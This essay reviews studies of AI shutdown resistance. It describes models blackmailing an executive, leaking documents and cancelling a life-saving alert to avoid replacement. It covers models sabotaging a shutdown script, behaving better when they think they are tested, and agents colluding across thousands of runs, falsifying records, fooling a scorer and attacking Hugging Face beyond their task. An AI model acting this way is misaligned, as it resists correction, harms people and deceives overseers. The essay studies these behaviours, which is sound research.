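In the control condition, the emails contained neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans, and all the models did their work. In another scenario, models faced a conflict of goals but no threat of replacement, and they leaked confidential documents to a rival company that shared their assigned goal. A conflict of goals can therefore be enough for a model to act against its employer, without anything that looks like fear.

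Anthropic also tested the reverse case, a threat of replacement without a conflict of goals. The model was given no particular goal, and according to the emails, the new system would have exactly the same priorities. Most models still blackmailed the executive. This counts against the idea that an AI resists replacement only to protect its goal, since Bostrom's AI would have no reason to object to a successor that shared its goal. But some models wrote in their reasoning that they couldn't verify the promise about the successor. Others argued that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for the company, and a few simply cited the importance of self-preservation. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes.

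In the most extreme scenario, the executive is trapped in a room where he will die unless an automatic alert brings help, and the model can cancel the alert. A majority of the models canceled it in at least some runs. Anthropic stressed that the scenario was very contrived. Still, it is the only one of these experiments in which a model lets a human die because of what he would otherwise do to it. The executive would go ahead with replacing the model if he survived, so his death directly prevents the replacement.

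Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was real, and in about 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. One explanation is that models behave better when they think someone is assessing them, in which case tests understate the danger. But Anthropic didn't control which conclusion the model reached. A model that was already going to use the affair may also have been more likely to treat the emails as genuine, so the belief may not explain the whole difference.

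### Thirteen models and a shutdown script

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test that involved no affair or victim. In Thorstad's account, Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. The researchers counted it as resistance if the model still managed to answer further questions. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

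Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. When the user's message told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when the message told it to comply even if this left its task unfinished, and to 2% only when the message said that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

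Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. Mao cites rates of up to 97% in runs with an explicit instruction not to interfere.

Thorstad accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but he thinks this is far from an AI resisting while it causes a catastrophe. Nothing in the maths test would have harmed anyone. It is also one study of one task, and the resistance that continued despite clear instructions came mostly from one model out of 13. The last point is fair about the runs in which Palisade asked the models to comply, but in the runs without that request, models from two companies usually resisted.

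Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were confused about what their users wanted, so they ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they warned the model in advance that it might have to shut down and should comply, it complied immediately in 84% of 1,000 runs. In the remaining runs, its reasoning was usually about finishing the maths, and often about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The researchers then rewrote the instructions to say that shutdown mattered more than the maths and to explain how to comply. The model complied in all 1,000 runs, and did so again when they said they would wipe it and install a newer model. The same wording also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

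In another version, the request to shut down came after the model had handed in its answers, and all three models tested complied every time. A model trying to stay on for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist then as in the middle of the task, so this is good evidence that resistance during the task was aimed at finishing the maths. The result covers only those three models, which did not include Grok 4, the hardest to persuade.

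Palisade had never claimed that the models valued survival for its own sake, and both teams think that much of the resistance came from a drive to finish the task. How reassuring that is remains in dispute. If one clear sentence is enough to make a model give way, developers can write it, but they have to anticipate the need for it. During a long project, a model will also meet many other obstacles, such as a spending limit, a locked account or a colleague who has to approve each step, and the task gives it a reason to get around each of them.

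### Models that protect other models

Developers have since released stronger models, so these rates describe the systems of 2025 and may be too high or too low for current ones. Fortune (2026) reports on a newer University of California study of a different behavior, "peer preservation", in which AI models acted to keep other models from being shut down. They did this more often when they knew that other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or perhaps something like solidarity with other AIs.

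These two explanations have nearly opposite implications for humans. A model with a general aversion to harming other agents might also be reluctant to harm people. Solidarity among AIs would make it harder to use one AI to catch or shut down another, and easier for several early-stage AIs to act together.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large number of AI agents that OpenAI was testing acted together to break into a real company, Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

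The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent gets a known flaw in a program and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Some of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave one another messages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

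Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving the tasks. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the data, so they spent the following days trying to fool a check that OpenAI wasn't running. As part of this effort, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, where they hoped to find information about the scorer.

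The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, which let the investigators look for motives. They used an AI to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
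| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An agent could have several reasons, so the numbers add up to more than 100. None of the reasons is about avoiding shutdown or weakening the people who could order it.

Some agents ran experiments that were likely to end their run or ruin their task, because the results would help other agents. One with a large budget left hesitated to give it up, then agreed when other agents urged it to. This is evidence against a strong wish to keep running, but it is weaker than it seems, because many of the volunteers thought their own attempt was already worthless. Ending a run also leaves the underlying model intact, so sacrificing one doesn't show a lack of interest in survival, any more than a worker bee's death defending the hive does.

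The agents' reasoning hardly mentions humans at all, which is more telling. METR found that the agents falsified some records of their actions, but they did so to deceive the scorer, not people. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives an example of the most serious deception of humans that the search found, in which an agent proposed a harmful software change under a misleading description. When Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, one of them guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered. An agent on its guard against humans would surely have considered that they had noticed the break-in.

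If the agents had wanted to keep their model in use, attacking a well-known company for days would also have been a bad way to do it. About 95% of them were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI deactivated and locked away after the incident. But an AI can fear something and still plan badly, so this is weaker evidence than the agents' own reasoning.

The agents weren't considerate of humans either. Many noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. In roughly 1,300 records of agents at work, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. In this respect the incident fits the ant comparison better than the claim about threats, because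 Hugging Face had something the agents could use and they gave very little weight to its owners' wishes.

The incident also gives reason to doubt the reply that clear instructions would solve the problem. The agents had clear instructions to use the intended flaw and a warning that other methods would fail. They understood this, discussed it at length, and spent most of their effort on getting around the restriction. Clear wording worked in DeepMind's test, where obeying took one command, but it worked much less well here, where obeying meant giving up on the task.

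The incident does support the possibility that large numbers of AIs could act together without permission. In Schelling's example, a mob can't rush a man with six bullets because nobody wants to go first. In the incident, agents volunteered to go first, handed out assignments and let one another veto risky steps. When one asked whether it could email a researcher to get access to some data, another refused on ethical grounds, and the first agent obeyed. But nearly all of them were copies of the same model, and OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. AIs from different companies, with different goals, might find it much harder to act together.

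These findings depend on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used because there was too much material to read themselves. The same model was behind about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it read about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They didn't have time to check the classification of motives in detail. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what drives its behaviour. The investigators could therefore have overlooked a few agents that wanted to survive, though a motive that most agents shared would have been hard to miss.

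One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last. A reader of that post offers a simpler explanation than hostility to humans: the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped it do so.

### Three readings

The reader's explanation applies to more than Hugging Face. On this reading, a model resists shutdown only so that it can finish its task, and has no further interest in its own survival. This fits the maths tests well. The claim about early-stage AIs also depends on this reading, because it rests on instrumental reasons. The resistance would end with each task and return with the next, and it would matter most in long projects.

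A second possibility is that training has led AI systems to value staying on as an end, not just as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how this can happen. In its example, an assistant watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that can't tell the difference may keep serving vegetables when she would prefer a healthier ice cream. Common ways of training AIs on human choices have the same weakness, because people favour steps that lead to good results as well as the results themselves.

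Even a small confusion of this kind can do a lot of damage. In a version of their example with invented numbers, a machine earns 20 points each time it reaches its goal. To get there it must pass through a step that takes away 1 point, and afterwards it must wait about 100 moves before it can try again. A full round takes about 102 moves and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per move. If people decide to reward the machine for being on the right track, training might give it 1 point for being at the step instead of taking 1 away. A full round is then worth 21 points, or about 0.21 per move, but the machine can get 1 point per move by staying at the step. It stays there, never reaches the goal again, and loses a point with every move under the original scoring, which is the one people care about.

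Marklund and colleagues don't apply their argument to shutdown, but an AI has to stay on to do almost anything people want it to do. If people consistently prefer runs in which the AI keeps going to runs in which it stops early, it might learn to value keeping going. Such an AI would resist shutdown even when it had nothing left to do.

The third reading is that the model was imitating its training text. Mao thinks the blackmail most likely reflects a pattern in that text, which is full of people trying to stay alive. The text also contains many stories about machines that turn on their makers. Anthropic's scenario resembles one of them, and a reader of thrillers could guess that the affair is there to be used for blackmail. Mao supports this reading by arguing that current models don't derive instrumental goals. The Hugging Face agents make that hard to believe, since they reasoned in detail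 about what would help them and invented ways to get it. But a model could derive such goals in one situation and follow a familiar story in another.

Imitation wouldn't make the behaviour harmless. Someone whose AI blackmails him because that is how such stories go is no better off than if it had a reason of its own. The difference is in what people could do about it, and in when they should expect it. The three readings make different predictions about several experiments:

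| Experiment | If staying on is a means to the task | If it has become an end | If the model is imitating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ask the model to shut down after it has finished** | It complies. | It resists. | It depends on how much the scene resembles a story. |
| **Promise a successor that will do the same work** | It accepts, if it believes the promise. | It resists. | It depends on the scene. |
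| **Make the same threat without dramatic details** | Little changes. | Little changes. | It resists much less. |
| **Train a model without stories of rebellious AIs** | Little changes. | Little changes. | It resists much less. |

DeepMind has done the first experiment, and the result favours the first reading. The result of Anthropic's version of the second experiment counts against it, although the models that doubted the promise could still have been protecting their work. Palisade's test had few dramatic details and many models still resisted, so models can resist without a dramatic scenario. But the test differs from Anthropic's in too many other ways to settle the question in the third row. A proper comparison would use the same emails with and without the affair, and give the model a mundane way to delay the replacement, such as marking a form as incomplete.

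Mao describes a test that comes close to this. Migliarini and colleagues (2026) ask a model whether a company should upgrade its software. In one version the model is the system already in use, and in the other it is the proposed replacement. The model is biased in its own favour if it invents costs of switching when it would be replaced and dismisses the same costs when it would be the replacement. A model that cared only about giving good advice would have no reason to do this. But the test can't distinguish the second reading from the third, because people defend their jobs in the same way and the model may have picked up the habit from them.

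To separate those two, researchers would have to look at how the behaviour developed. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of serious incidents to check whether particular runs of reinforcement learning strengthened the misbehaviour. Developers could give the same shutdown test to copies of a model saved at different stages of training. If the model already resisted after learning from human text, before it was rewarded for completing tasks, imitation would be the likelier explanation. If resistance appeared only as the rewards accumulated, it would more likely be a means of finishing the task or an end the model had learned to pursue. Asking the model to shut down once its work was done would help to show which.
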